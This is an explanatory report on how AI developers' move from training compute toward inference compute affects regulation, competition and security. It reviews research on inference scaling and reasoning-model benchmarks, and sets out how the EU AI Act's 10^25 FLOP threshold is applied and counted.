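# How the shift from training compute to inference compute affects AI policy, competition and security

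## Training compute, inference compute and why the balance is moving

Training compute is the total computation used to build an artificial intelligence model, and inference compute is the computation used each time someone runs the trained model. Both are measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplications. The largest language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, take well over 10^25 (a one followed by 25 zeros) FLOP to train.

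Until 2024, developers improved AI models mainly by increasing training compute. Since then, a growing part of the improvement has come from inference compute, which developers use partly on customers' tasks and partly in their own laboratories. Governments had written laws and export controls, and investors had paid for data centres, assuming that training determined most of what a model could do. Where that assumption is wrong, a law based on training compute can fail to cover a capable model, and a company's costs can rise with every hard question a customer asks. The change has been gradual, and people who study it disagree about how large it will be.

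### From raw text to a working product

In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), the Oxford researcher Toby Ord divides the life of a language model into pre-training, post-training and deployment. In pre-training, the developer has the model repeatedly predict the next token in a very large body of text. A token is a unit of text, often part of a word. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, so that the correct token would have been slightly more likely. The result is a base model, which holds a great deal of knowledge but does not reliably follow instructions.

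Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score may reflect human preferences or another model's judgement. In mathematics and programming, it can come from checking whether the answer is right. Developers have used such scores to produce reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. At deployment, the weights stay fixed. The model reads a request and produces its reply one token at a time, and each token requires computation.

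In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Ord compared pre-training to putting an employee through school and university, and inference to the hours the employee then spends on a particular job. A language model that answers immediately is like someone dictating a report for a client without revising it.

For years, most language models used about 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. The developer pays for both stages before the model brings in any revenue, usually by renting chips. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, own very little of the hardware they use. Once the model is deployed, each request adds to the developer's costs, which it tries to recover from customers. With an open-weight model, whose weights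 anyone can download, whoever runs the model pays for the compute.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) said that most AI compute already went to inference, because services such as search and translation answer billions of people. Companies were therefore already spending heavily on inference before late 2024. Since then, developers have changed what that spending can buy by learning to make models work longer on each question. The paper treated the inference compute of a deployment as essentially the size of the model multiplied by the number of copies running, which leaves out how long the model works on each question.

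### Why policy settled on training compute

A regulator who wants to single out the few most powerful models needs a measure that is available early, ideally before the models exist. Training compute fits well because the developer can calculate it before the run begins from the chosen model size, the amount of text and the number of passes over that text. Tests of a model's abilities can't be run until the model exists.

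Sastry and colleagues gave further reasons to govern AI through compute. Large training runs are hard to hide because they need thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power. A government can stop a buyer from getting chips, whereas data, algorithms and model weights are easy to copy. Compute is also simple to measure and report, and a handful of firms control key steps in making the chips. Export controls on chips rely on the same facts.

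Training compute was a useful indicator of a model's abilities because, for a decade, models had gained more sophisticated abilities as developers used more of it. The largest training runs often cost tens of millions of dollars by early 2024, so few companies could afford them. Lawmakers could therefore regulate those companies and exempt nearly everyone else by setting a training-compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a law or agreement imposes duties. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since rescinded, set a threshold that no publicly known model had then reached, and the European Union and California adopted thresholds too.

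Sastry and colleagues knew that training compute was a proxy measure. One of their concerns was that an enhancement might drastically change what a model could do without adding much to its training compute. Seven months after they published, OpenAI released a model that nearly fit this description.

### The change of late 2024

OpenAI released an early version of its o1 model on 12 September 2024. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the model's accuracy on a hard mathematics exam rose smoothly with more reinforcement learning, and also with more time spent thinking about each problem. Both charts used a logarithmic scale for compute, where each equal step multiplies the amount, so steady gains in accuracy required larger and larger increases in compute.

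Two months later, the Reuters article *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI* (Hu and Tong, 2024) described delays and disappointing results at major laboratories trying to surpass GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early advocate of larger training runs, told Reuters that gains from scaling up pre-training had plateaued. He had by then founded a competitor that was looking for an alternative. Developers had used up the easily available text, and hardware failures and power shortages were hindering the largest runs.

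Together the two events suggested that one way of improving models had stopped working just as another became available. The evidence since then is mixed. OpenAI built a much larger model, GPT-4.5, with about ten times the compute of GPT-4 according to Ord, but did little to promote it. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that OpenAI probably thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. But the problem may have been specific to OpenAI. SemiAnalysis writes that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o, and got 18 months of gains from post-training alone, while Google, Anthropic and xAI still got significant improvements from larger pre-training runs.

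Another explanation is that post-training had become a cheaper way to improve models, whether or not pre-training had reached a plateau. Epoch AI gives the hypothetical example of a model with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training. Tripling the pre-training would add $400 million, while tripling the post-training would add only $4 million. Once new reasoning methods made tripling post-training at least as useful as tripling pre-training, any company short of time and chips would choose the post-training. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these methods let a developer cut pre-training about tenfold and keep the same performance, which is probably why GPT-5, in August 2025, took less training compute than GPT-4.5. This seems to explain OpenAI's choices better than the claim that pre-training had stopped working, since it also fits the gains that other companies kept making.

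### Three ways to spend more inference

Inference scaling means improving a model's performance by using more inference compute per task. The simplest way is to let the model reason for longer. A reasoning model breaks a problem into steps, finds mistakes and tries another approach when one fails, in text that the user may not see. Whoever runs the model can set a token budget, which limits how many tokens it can use on one task.

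Another way to use more inference compute is to have the model answer the same question many times and then select an answer by voting, by scoring the answers with a second model or, for computer programs, by running tests. OpenAI used both voting and scoring with o1, whose result on the mathematics exam rose from 74% with one attempt per problem to 93% when a scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts. Extra attempts help little if the selection method can't identify a good answer.

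Many agents can also work together on a large job. An agent is a model that carries out a task in steps, often with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. One copy of the model divides the job among other copies, then collects and checks their results. The copies work on different parts of the job instead of repeatedly attempting the same one, but they also use tokens for instructions and for reading one another's results.

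Combining these methods multiplies the compute used. A model that reasons ten times as long in each of 64 attempts uses 640 times the compute. A developer can reserve this for questions where it is worthwhile, whereas a model made bigger in pre-training uses more compute on easy questions too. Ord expects the largest gains on tasks with checkable answers and tasks that take people a long time. He notes that many techniques reach a plateau, beyond which more compute does not help without new research.

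### Where the inference goes

Ord's main contribution is to distinguish two uses of the extra inference compute. Inference at deployment serves users' tasks after a model's release, while inference during training produces data or feedback inside the laboratory for training a model. The computation may look the same on the chip, but the two uses have very different consequences for people outside the laboratory.

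Spending at deployment has to be repeated with every use. In the essay where Ord first set out the distinction, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), there is a rule of thumb for comparing it with pre-training, counted in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

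A hundredfold increase in inference compute (two orders of magnitude) is then equivalent to about 25 times as much pre-training compute (1.4 orders of magnitude). Matching a tenfold increase in pre-training would take about 27 times as much inference. But the model with more pre-training would also be larger and more expensive to run, which brings the difference closer to the tenfold cost per use that Ord gave 80,000 Hours.

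That recurring cost limits how fast a new ability can spread. The chips that trained a model can later run many copies of it, but if each task needs 100 times the inference, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. In the interview, Ord imagines a system two generations beyond GPT-4, with each generation representing a hundredfold increase in compute. If all of the improvement came from inference at deployment, work that might have cost $1 an hour would cost $10,000 an hour. People could study such a system, and governments could see it demonstrated, well before it was cheap enough to have much effect. The figures are illustrative, and prices fall, but they help explain why Ord expects inference scaling to make the arrival of powerful models less abrupt.

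Inference during training has no such limit. A laboratory can run a model at great expense, keep its best outputs and train on them. One form of this is distillation, which trains one model to imitate the outputs of another, or of the same model run at greater cost. The developer pays once, the improvement is stored in the weights, and the new model can be cheap to run in many copies. DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero became far better than the best human players by repeating this cycle, although Ord doubts that it will work as well for language models. Because all of this can happen before release, people outside the company may not know how capable its best model has become.

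Training and inference are hard to tell apart in company figures. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about equally between research and development and serving users. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) estimates that less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. Research figures combine inference during training with pre-training and experiments. In principle, this inference also counts towards training compute. Epoch AI asks whether a small model's total should include the training of a larger model that wrote its data, and there is no settled answer.

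### Training compute is still growing

Developers have not replaced training compute with inference compute. The November 2026 version of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. There are signs of a pause within that trend. Most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. In July 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still that of xAI's year-old Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. But outsiders can count only the runs whose compute they can estimate.

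Epoch AI argued in 2025 that such a pause could not last, because labs could scale up post-training without adding much to total training compute only while post-training was small. By one estimate, post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months, which would close a hundredfold gap with pre-training in eight months. Ord cites reports that xAI used roughly as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pre-training. Once the two are equal, any large increase in post-training also means a large increase in total training compute. Ord sees Grok 4's modest improvement as evidence, though inconclusive, that reinforcement learning on that scale is very inefficient.

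More training can also increase the benefit of extra inference compute. *T1* (2025) gave an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B, different amounts of reinforcement learning and tested each version with answers of different lengths on the 2024 edition of the exam that OpenAI had used. Accuracy rose with answer length, and it rose more steeply in the versions with more reinforcement learning. This is one model on one exam, but the result is consistent with developers' current practice of training a model to use a long chain of reasoning, then paying for the compute to generate it.

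Faster progress has coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which combined more reinforcement learning with longer answers. The best score on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Because the two changes came together, the index can't be used to separate their effects.

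## OpenAI's o1 and o3: how far longer running replaces more training

Much of the argument about inference scaling goes back to the two charts that OpenAI published with o1. One plots the model's accuracy on the AIME, a qualifying exam for the United States mathematics olympiad, against the compute used on each problem. The points rise in nearly a straight line, but the compute axis is logarithmic, so each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the compute by roughly the same factor.

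### Reading o1's chart

A straight line on a chart of this kind has the equation

accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(compute)

where a is the accuracy with one unit of compute and b is the number of percentage points that each tenfold increase adds. Suppose that a is 20% and b is 20 points. The model then needs 10 units of compute to reach 40%, 100 units to reach 60% and 1,000 units to reach 80%. Going from 60% to 80% takes 900 extra units, a hundred times as many as going from 20% to 40%.

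OpenAI put no numbers on the compute axis, so nobody outside the company can work out b for o1, but the model's results with repeated attempts give some idea. It scored 74% on the AIME with one attempt per problem and 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts, so 64 times the compute added 9 points. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, the same increase added less than one point.

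Models can produce a straight line like this without any clever reasoning. Ord's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Forethought, 2025) compares o1's chart with *Large Language Monkeys*, an experiment in which researchers ran language models up to thousands of times on each problem and kept the best answer. Those results also formed nearly straight lines between scores of about 20% and 80%.

To see why, imagine a test with equal numbers of problems that a model has a one-in-10, one-in-100 and one-in-1,000 chance of solving on each attempt. Ten attempts per problem will solve most of the first group, 100 most of the second and 1,000 most of the third, so each tenfold increase in attempts adds about the same number of points. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) derives the same pattern from a more detailed mathematical model, which treats reasoning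 as a partly random walk through the skills that a language model has learned.

Ord could not tell from the chart whether o1 does better than brute force, but he guesses that it does because OpenAI took so long to develop it. Checking whether a new system makes better use of inference compute requires comparing its whole curve with an older system's. If the new curve is further to the left, the new system gets the same scores at a fixed fraction of the cost. Ord would be more impressed by a steeper curve, or by one that levels off at a higher score, because dividing an exponentially rising cost by a constant does not help for long.

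OpenAI's other chart plots accuracy against training compute, also on a logarithmic scale. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* argues that this scale probably covers only reinforcement learning, because otherwise OpenAI would have had to build many versions of o1 with very incomplete pre-training, which would make little sense. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning alone was still affordable in 2024, whereas a tenfold increase in inference compute raises the cost of every answer.

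### o3 on the ARC-AGI puzzles

OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, demonstrated this at much greater expense. ARC-AGI is a set of visual puzzles that are easy for most people but had been very hard for language models. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024 without reasoning training, scored 5%. Using more inference compute already made o1 slow. It took 70 hours on 400 puzzles that GPT-4o finished in 30 minutes, according to *OpenAI o1 Results* by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark.

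ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (December 2024) gave results for a preview version of o3 on 100 private puzzles. The model scored 75.7% with six attempts per puzzle, and 87.5% with 1,024 attempts and about 172 times the compute. That is a gain of roughly 5 points for each tenfold increase in compute. Using the price of a related model, o3-pro, ARC Prize later estimated that the smaller run cost about $26 per puzzle and the larger one $4,560. It had paid people about $5 per puzzle. On a separate set of 400 public puzzles, the model left about 9% unsolved even at the higher compute setting, although people find the unsolved ones straightforward.

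ARC Prize thought the jump from GPT-4o to o3 required new methods, and that no amount of extra compute would have brought GPT-4 to the same score. That seems right for GPT-4, but the comparison with o1 is much less clear. Ord pointed out in the Forethought essay that nobody had tested o1 and o3 at the same cost per puzzle. The cheaper o3 run used more than 10 times as much inference compute as the cheapest o1 run, and the expensive one used more than 1,000 times as much. He thought o3 was probably better than o1 at equal cost.

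The models also differed in other ways. OpenAI had trained the preview version of o3 on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles, and nobody knows how much that helped. The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different version. So the ARC-AGI result is good evidence that a model already scoring 75% can gain more from extra inference, at an enormous price, but we can't use it to separate the effect of better training from that of longer running. That would require comparing a reasoning model with the model it was built from, using scores for answers of several lengths.

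### Splitting the gains of Claude 3.7 Sonnet

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet came close to meeting those conditions, because users could set how long it reasoned. Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025) used Epoch AI's test results to divide the model's improvement into two parts. It assumed that Anthropic had added reasoning training to a base model, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic has not confirmed this, although it described Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning as an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

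Ord plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores on MATH level 5, a set of competition problems for school students, against the number of tokens the model wrote. The scores lay on a straight line when the token axis was logarithmic. The base model's score was 6 percentage points below this line, which is the improvement from reinforcement learning when both models wrote the same number of tokens. Letting the reasoning model write longer answers, with up to 30 times as many tokens, added another 28 points. Longer answers therefore accounted for 82% of the total gain of 34 points.

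He repeated the procedure on GPQA Diamond and on OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of the mathematics exam:

| Benchmark | Gain at the same length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The 92% depends partly on using a straight line, which can't continue indefinitely because no score can exceed 100%. Ord also tried S-shaped curves, and the gain at equal length was still much smaller than the gain from running longer. His assumption about the base model is also fairly safe, because if Anthropic had made other improvements before adding the reasoning training, some of the 6 points would come from those, and reinforcement learning's share would be even smaller.

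Ord was disputing an earlier estimate by Anson Ho and Arden Berg, who had used the same two models. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025) estimated how much more pre-training a base model would have needed to match its reasoning version. Ho and Berg fitted a curve to the scores of models with different amounts of pre-training and read off the amount that corresponded to the reasoning model's score. It was around 10 times as much, with individual results between 1 and 100 times. They then compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning on and off, and concluded that training and longer reasoning had each contributed about half of the improvement.

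Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor even with extended reasoning switched off. Ho and Berg noted this but still counted the effect of those extra tokens as part of the effect of training. Ord removes it by comparing at equal length, so his measure is better on this point. The two estimates also use different units. Ho and Berg divide a multiple of pre-training compute, while Ord divides points on a test, so the estimates might not agree exactly even with perfect data.

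A more basic problem with saying that inference "caused" 82% of the gain is that the base model would probably not have gained 28 points from 30 times as many tokens. As Ord explains, reinforcement learning taught the model to use them. The T1 experiment also suggests this, since answers of the same length helped more after more reinforcement learning. Ord's percentages are best understood as the part of the improvement that someone has to pay for again with every use, which is the relevant figure for a company's costs or the number of copies it can run.

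The figure also covers only one model from early 2025, on three tests with definite answers. Ord would like to know whether another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would move the line up or mainly teach the model to use still longer answers. Outsiders can't easily find out, because each new public model contains other improvements too. Some tasks gain little from either reinforcement learning or longer answers. Ho and Berg found essentially no improvement from reasoning models on about 10% of the benchmarks they examined. Progress was hard to see on tasks such as guessing where someone took a photograph and writing fiction.

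### The exchange rate

None of this tells a regulator how much training a developer could avoid by running a model for longer. Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson had tried to answer that question before reasoning models existed, in Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* (2023). They examined five techniques, such as generating many answers and keeping the best, and looked for combinations of training and inference compute that gave equal performance. Their estimates depend heavily on the kind of task:

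| Kind of task | Extra inference compute | Training compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that don't need specific facts | 10 to 100 times | about 10 times |
| Tasks with sequential reasoning or easier subtasks | 100 to 1,000 times | about 100 times |
| Tasks with cheap checking and many parallel attempts | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

Villalobos and Atkinson found the largest savings only in programming and formal mathematics, where a computer can test each answer. They expected few economically important tasks to be testable in this way, but programming is one.

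Each technique can also replace training only up to a point. One experiment varied how many positions programs playing the board game Hex searched before each move. For weaker programs, about 40 times as much search could replace a tenfold increase in training, but this trade-off disappeared as the programs approached perfect play. Combining techniques extends the range, but usually reduces the training compute needed by a factor of no more than 100 to 1,000, because techniques that work in similar ways add little to one another. Ord drew on this research to estimate that ten times the inference has the same effect as 3 to 10 times the pre-training, until the gains level off after a few orders of magnitude.

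Three years later, there were enough reasoning models to check the estimate. Fernando Ruiloba Portilla did so in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (2026), during a fellowship with the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The team had proposed an international ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP. The ban would be of limited use if people could make up for the missing training by running models longer.

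Ruiloba Portilla collected public test results from Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models, and training compute estimates from Epoch AI. He used four benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, the 2025 AIME, Humanity's Last Exam (a very difficult set of academic questions), and a test of reasoning over long documents. He sorted the models into bands by training compute, then sorted the results within each band into eight groups by the number of tokens used. In each group he averaged the ten best scores. This produced one curve per band, showing how many tokens that band needed to reach a given score.

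Ruiloba Portilla's main result is that saving one order of magnitude of training compute requires about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference, or 25 times as much. Equivalently, ten times the inference can replace about 5 times the training, which is within Ord's range of 3 to 10 times. But the token counts he quotes give a lower figure. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models with about 10^24 FLOP of training needed 1.6 million tokens for the whole test, and models with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300, a ratio of 14.4, or 1.16 orders of magnitude. He does not explain the difference. Both figures fall within Villalobos and Atkinson's range of one to two orders, so his conclusion that the data agree with theirs still holds. But the difference between 14 and 25 times as much inference could matter to anyone setting a legal threshold.

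Neither number is very precise. Each comes from one score on one test, and the training figures for most closed models are outsiders' estimates. Tokens are also an imperfect measure of compute, because each token takes more compute in a larger model. If a developer splits a tenfold increase in training evenly between a larger model and more text, the model and the compute per token both grow about 3.2 times. The less-trained models would then need only about 4.5 to 8 times as much inference compute to match the more-trained ones. Developers have been making their models smaller relative to their training, so the correction may be smaller than this, but it still reduces the inference compute needed to replace training.

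For someone with only a few tasks, running a model longer takes far less compute than training a larger one, even at an exchange rate of 14 or 25 to one. By Villalobos and Atkinson's rule of thumb, a single inference, which for a language model means producing one token, takes roughly the square root of the compute used in training. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP would then need about 10^12 FLOP per token, and the 1.6 million tokens in the GPQA Diamond example would take 1.6×10^18 FLOP. Training the larger model instead would take an extra 9×10^24 FLOP. One could run the whole test several million times before the extra inference used as much compute as the extra training. A company serving hundreds of millions of people can reach that volume, so it has good reason to train the larger model. A laboratory that wants help with its own research, or a criminal with one difficult problem, will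 use far less inference than that.

### Where more tokens stopped helping

Longer running can replace training only while extra tokens still improve the score. Ruiloba Portilla found that scores levelled off as token use increased on all four benchmarks, for models from every half-year period he examined. Models with more training also scored higher at any given number of tokens. He concludes that training compute sets an upper limit on what inference can achieve, and that training-compute thresholds are therefore still useful.

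The curves changed over time in a mix of the ways Ord had described. Developers seem to have raised and extended them without making them steeper. Newer models scored higher with the same number of tokens. They could also generally use more tokens before reaching their best score, except on the long-document test. But the gain from each tenfold increase in tokens showed no consistent trend, and it fell on the AIME.

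His clearest comparison of models with different amounts of training is between gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open-weight models that OpenAI released on the same day. The larger one took about nine times as much training compute, and users can set both to low or high reasoning effort. The larger model scored higher on every benchmark at each setting. Which model gained more from extra reasoning depended on the task. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, where a model acts as a customer service agent, the smaller model gained more.

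Ruiloba Portilla's explanation is that the smaller model had enough ability to make progress on the easier tasks by thinking longer, but not on the harder ones. If so, more inference is a poor replacement for training on the harder tasks, which would worry a regulator most, because only the better-trained model can make full use of the extra inference. The pattern across benchmarks fits this explanation only roughly, and each gain is measured from just two data points, one at low effort and one at high effort.

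The plateaus are weaker evidence of a limit than they appear. Once a model has found the answer to an exam question, further tokens can't raise its score. More importantly, most of the curves join the results of different models, each run at one of its usual settings, so they don't show what would happen if someone gave the best model ten times as many tokens. When the models with the longest answers score worse than others, they may simply be inefficient. Ruiloba Portilla also left out repeated attempts followed by selection, the technique for which Villalobos and Atkinson had found by far the largest savings.

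### Gains beyond the lengths used in training

James Tillman's *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (2026), which Forethought published three months after Ruiloba Portilla's analysis, argues that some recent models keep improving when they reason for longer than they did in training. Suppose a developer trains a model on tasks that each use at most 100,000 tokens of reasoning. Some models gain nothing from going beyond 100,000 tokens after release, while others continue to improve with a million or even a billion. Tillman calls this ability compute extrapolation. He believes that o1 and R1, an early reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, lacked it, and that laboratories only began to master it in the year before the essay, perhaps only for certain kinds of work.

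A few unusually long tasks in training could make the limit look much higher than it is, so Tillman sets it at the amount N for which 99% of training compute goes to tasks that each use N or less. He then describes extrapolation by its ceiling and its slope. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising, so if gains end at 20 times N, the ceiling is 20. Tillman thinks many cases may have no ceiling, or one between a thousand and a million.

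The slope compares the gains beyond N with those below it. Let f be a curve fitted to the model's performance up to N and then extended. At some larger amount of compute C, the slope is the number p for which

performance at C = f(N) + p × [f(C) − f(N)]

If p is 1, the model keeps improving at its earlier rate, and if p is 0, it has stopped improving. If every tenfold increase below N added 10 points and p is 0.5, the first tenfold increase above N would add 5.

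Tillman expects extrapolation to work best where a model can recognise small amounts of progress, as in mathematics or breaking into computer systems. Extrapolation should improve as developers get better at making models keep track of long jobs and divide them among several agents. If he is right, a model's training no longer sets a firm limit on what it can do, because someone with enough money can run it for longer than the developer ever tried. But N is a company secret, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a model is extrapolating or its developer has trained it on longer tasks. Ruiloba Portilla's finding that newer models can use more tokens would fit either explanation.

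The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of work. A multiple-choice question may need a few thousand tokens of reasoning, after which there is little left to do. An agent writing a large program or trying to break into a computer network can try something, see what happens and build on the result. In tests by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), agents' success rate on computer security tasks rose steadily with the compute allowed for each task. METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, writes that there is some reason to think new models gain most at high levels of spending, where they reach scores that earlier models could hardly have reached however much was spent.

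Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons why compute per task has been rising: models are taking on larger tasks, and they are using more compute relative to what a person would charge for the same task. Only the second, inference scaling, makes a new ability too expensive for most uses. An agent that spends $500 on a job worth $5,000 of an engineer's time uses many tokens but is still cheap, whereas the larger o3 run on ARC-AGI cost about 900 times as much as paying a person.

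A long task also doesn't guarantee continuing gains. *Humans Don't Just Sample* (2026) tested current agents on a two-week programming contest from 2022. The agents stopped improving within 24 hours, while the best human contestants kept raising their scores for the full two weeks. METR also expects agents' returns to flatten sooner than people's on most tasks today, but says this could change. Tillman's effect should appear more easily in programming contests than in most settings because they give constant feedback on progress, yet the agents in this contest were still much worse than people at using extra time.

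A model's ability is therefore difficult to describe with one number. METR argues that if performance is still rising at the highest level of spending tried, a score at a fixed level is not a satisfactory measure, and it can help to report the return on further spending as well. If scores rise in a straight line when spending is plotted on a logarithmic axis, that return could be the points gained from each tenfold increase in spending. Where scores follow a power law instead, METR uses the elasticity, which compares proportional changes in score and spending. With an elasticity of 0.5, for example, quadrupling spending doubles the score, whatever the starting amount.

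## The EU AI Act: a legal line drawn in training compute

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model is among the most capable in the world if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and it places extra duties on the model's developer. The presumption does not depend on how much inference compute the model uses after release. The Act entered into force in August 2024, six weeks before OpenAI released the early version of o1.

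### Two tiers of general-purpose models

General-purpose AI models can do many different tasks, and other companies can build them into their own products. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces the rules for them through its AI Office. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally belongs in the lower tier if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Its developer must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

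The upper tier is for models with "systemic risk", which the Act ties to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. Its developer must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The risks include cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Developers of open-source models can often skip the documentation duties, but not in the upper tier.

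A large company can reach 10^25 FLOP fairly easily. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at half their peak speed, would take about 23 days. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts the cost at roughly $7 million.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that it will. Companies reserve their chips in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate total training compute before pre-training starts and to keep checking the estimate afterwards. A developer can argue that its model doesn't belong in the upper tier, but it must supply evidence, such as benchmark scores, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It can't use its safety measures as grounds for leaving the tier.

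### Designation, and a number that has not moved

Training compute creates only a presumption that a model belongs in the upper tier. Under Article 51, a model belongs there if it has high-impact capabilities, whatever its training compute, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission can make that decision, called designation, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The criteria, listed in an annex, include benchmark results and how many people the model reaches.

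A model trained with 10^24 FLOP can therefore still face the extra duties, but its developer does not have to notify the Commission. Until the Commission adopts other indicators, only the compute threshold and a related rule for modified models require notification. For any other model, the Commission has to notice it, assess it and issue a decision. The extra duties begin when the Commission informs the developer, who can ask for a reassessment six months later.

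The Commission can also change the threshold through a delegated act, a measure that lets it change details of an existing law. Article 51 requires it to do so when better algorithms or hardware have made the threshold outdated. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one. Tens of models were likely to exceed the threshold in the following months. On 27 July 2026, the official text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* still gave the threshold as 10^25. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended other parts of the Act that month, did not change it.

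### What became enforceable in August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models, and require a developer to reduce risks or withdraw a model from the market. It can also fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that refusing a request for information is enough for a fine and that the powers extend to companies based outside Europe. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

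*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by November 2026 the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. But its evaluation unit had only 36 staff shortly before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If tens of models are above the line, that is perhaps one person per model, or fewer.

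### What counts as training compute

The threshold applies to the "cumulative" computation used for training. A recital, one of the explanatory passages before the Act's articles, extends this to all methods meant to improve a model before deployment, and it names synthetic data generation as one of them. Synthetic data is training material that an AI model has produced. The European Commission tells developers to count, as a general rule, all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities, and then gives exceptions:

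| Computation | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Updating the model's weights, in pre-training or later | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merges into this one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the larger model that a distilled model imitates | No |
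| Training separate models that score answers during reinforcement learning | No |
| Evaluations and safety tests | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No |

Developers can work out the main part of the total from chip use or from the design of the model. For most language models, the second method comes down to

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where the parameters are the model's weights and the tokens are those it was trained on. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the weights takes another four. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 3.8×10^25 FLOP, and Erben and colleagues got 4.06×10^25 from a more detailed calculation. The Commission accepts estimates within 30%.

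Counting discarded samples can make a large difference. Suppose a model writes 100 answers of equal length and its developer trains it on the best 10. At two operations per parameter for each token, writing the answers takes 200 units of computation. Training on the best 10 takes another 60. The Commission counts all 260 units. If it left out the discarded answers, the total would be 80.

Under this rule, inference during training counts toward the legal total, and it can be most of the compute a developer uses. Erben and colleagues calculate that when DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero, choosing each move by search took about 5.4×10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took only about 10^11. Leaving out the search would have missed more than 99% of the computation.

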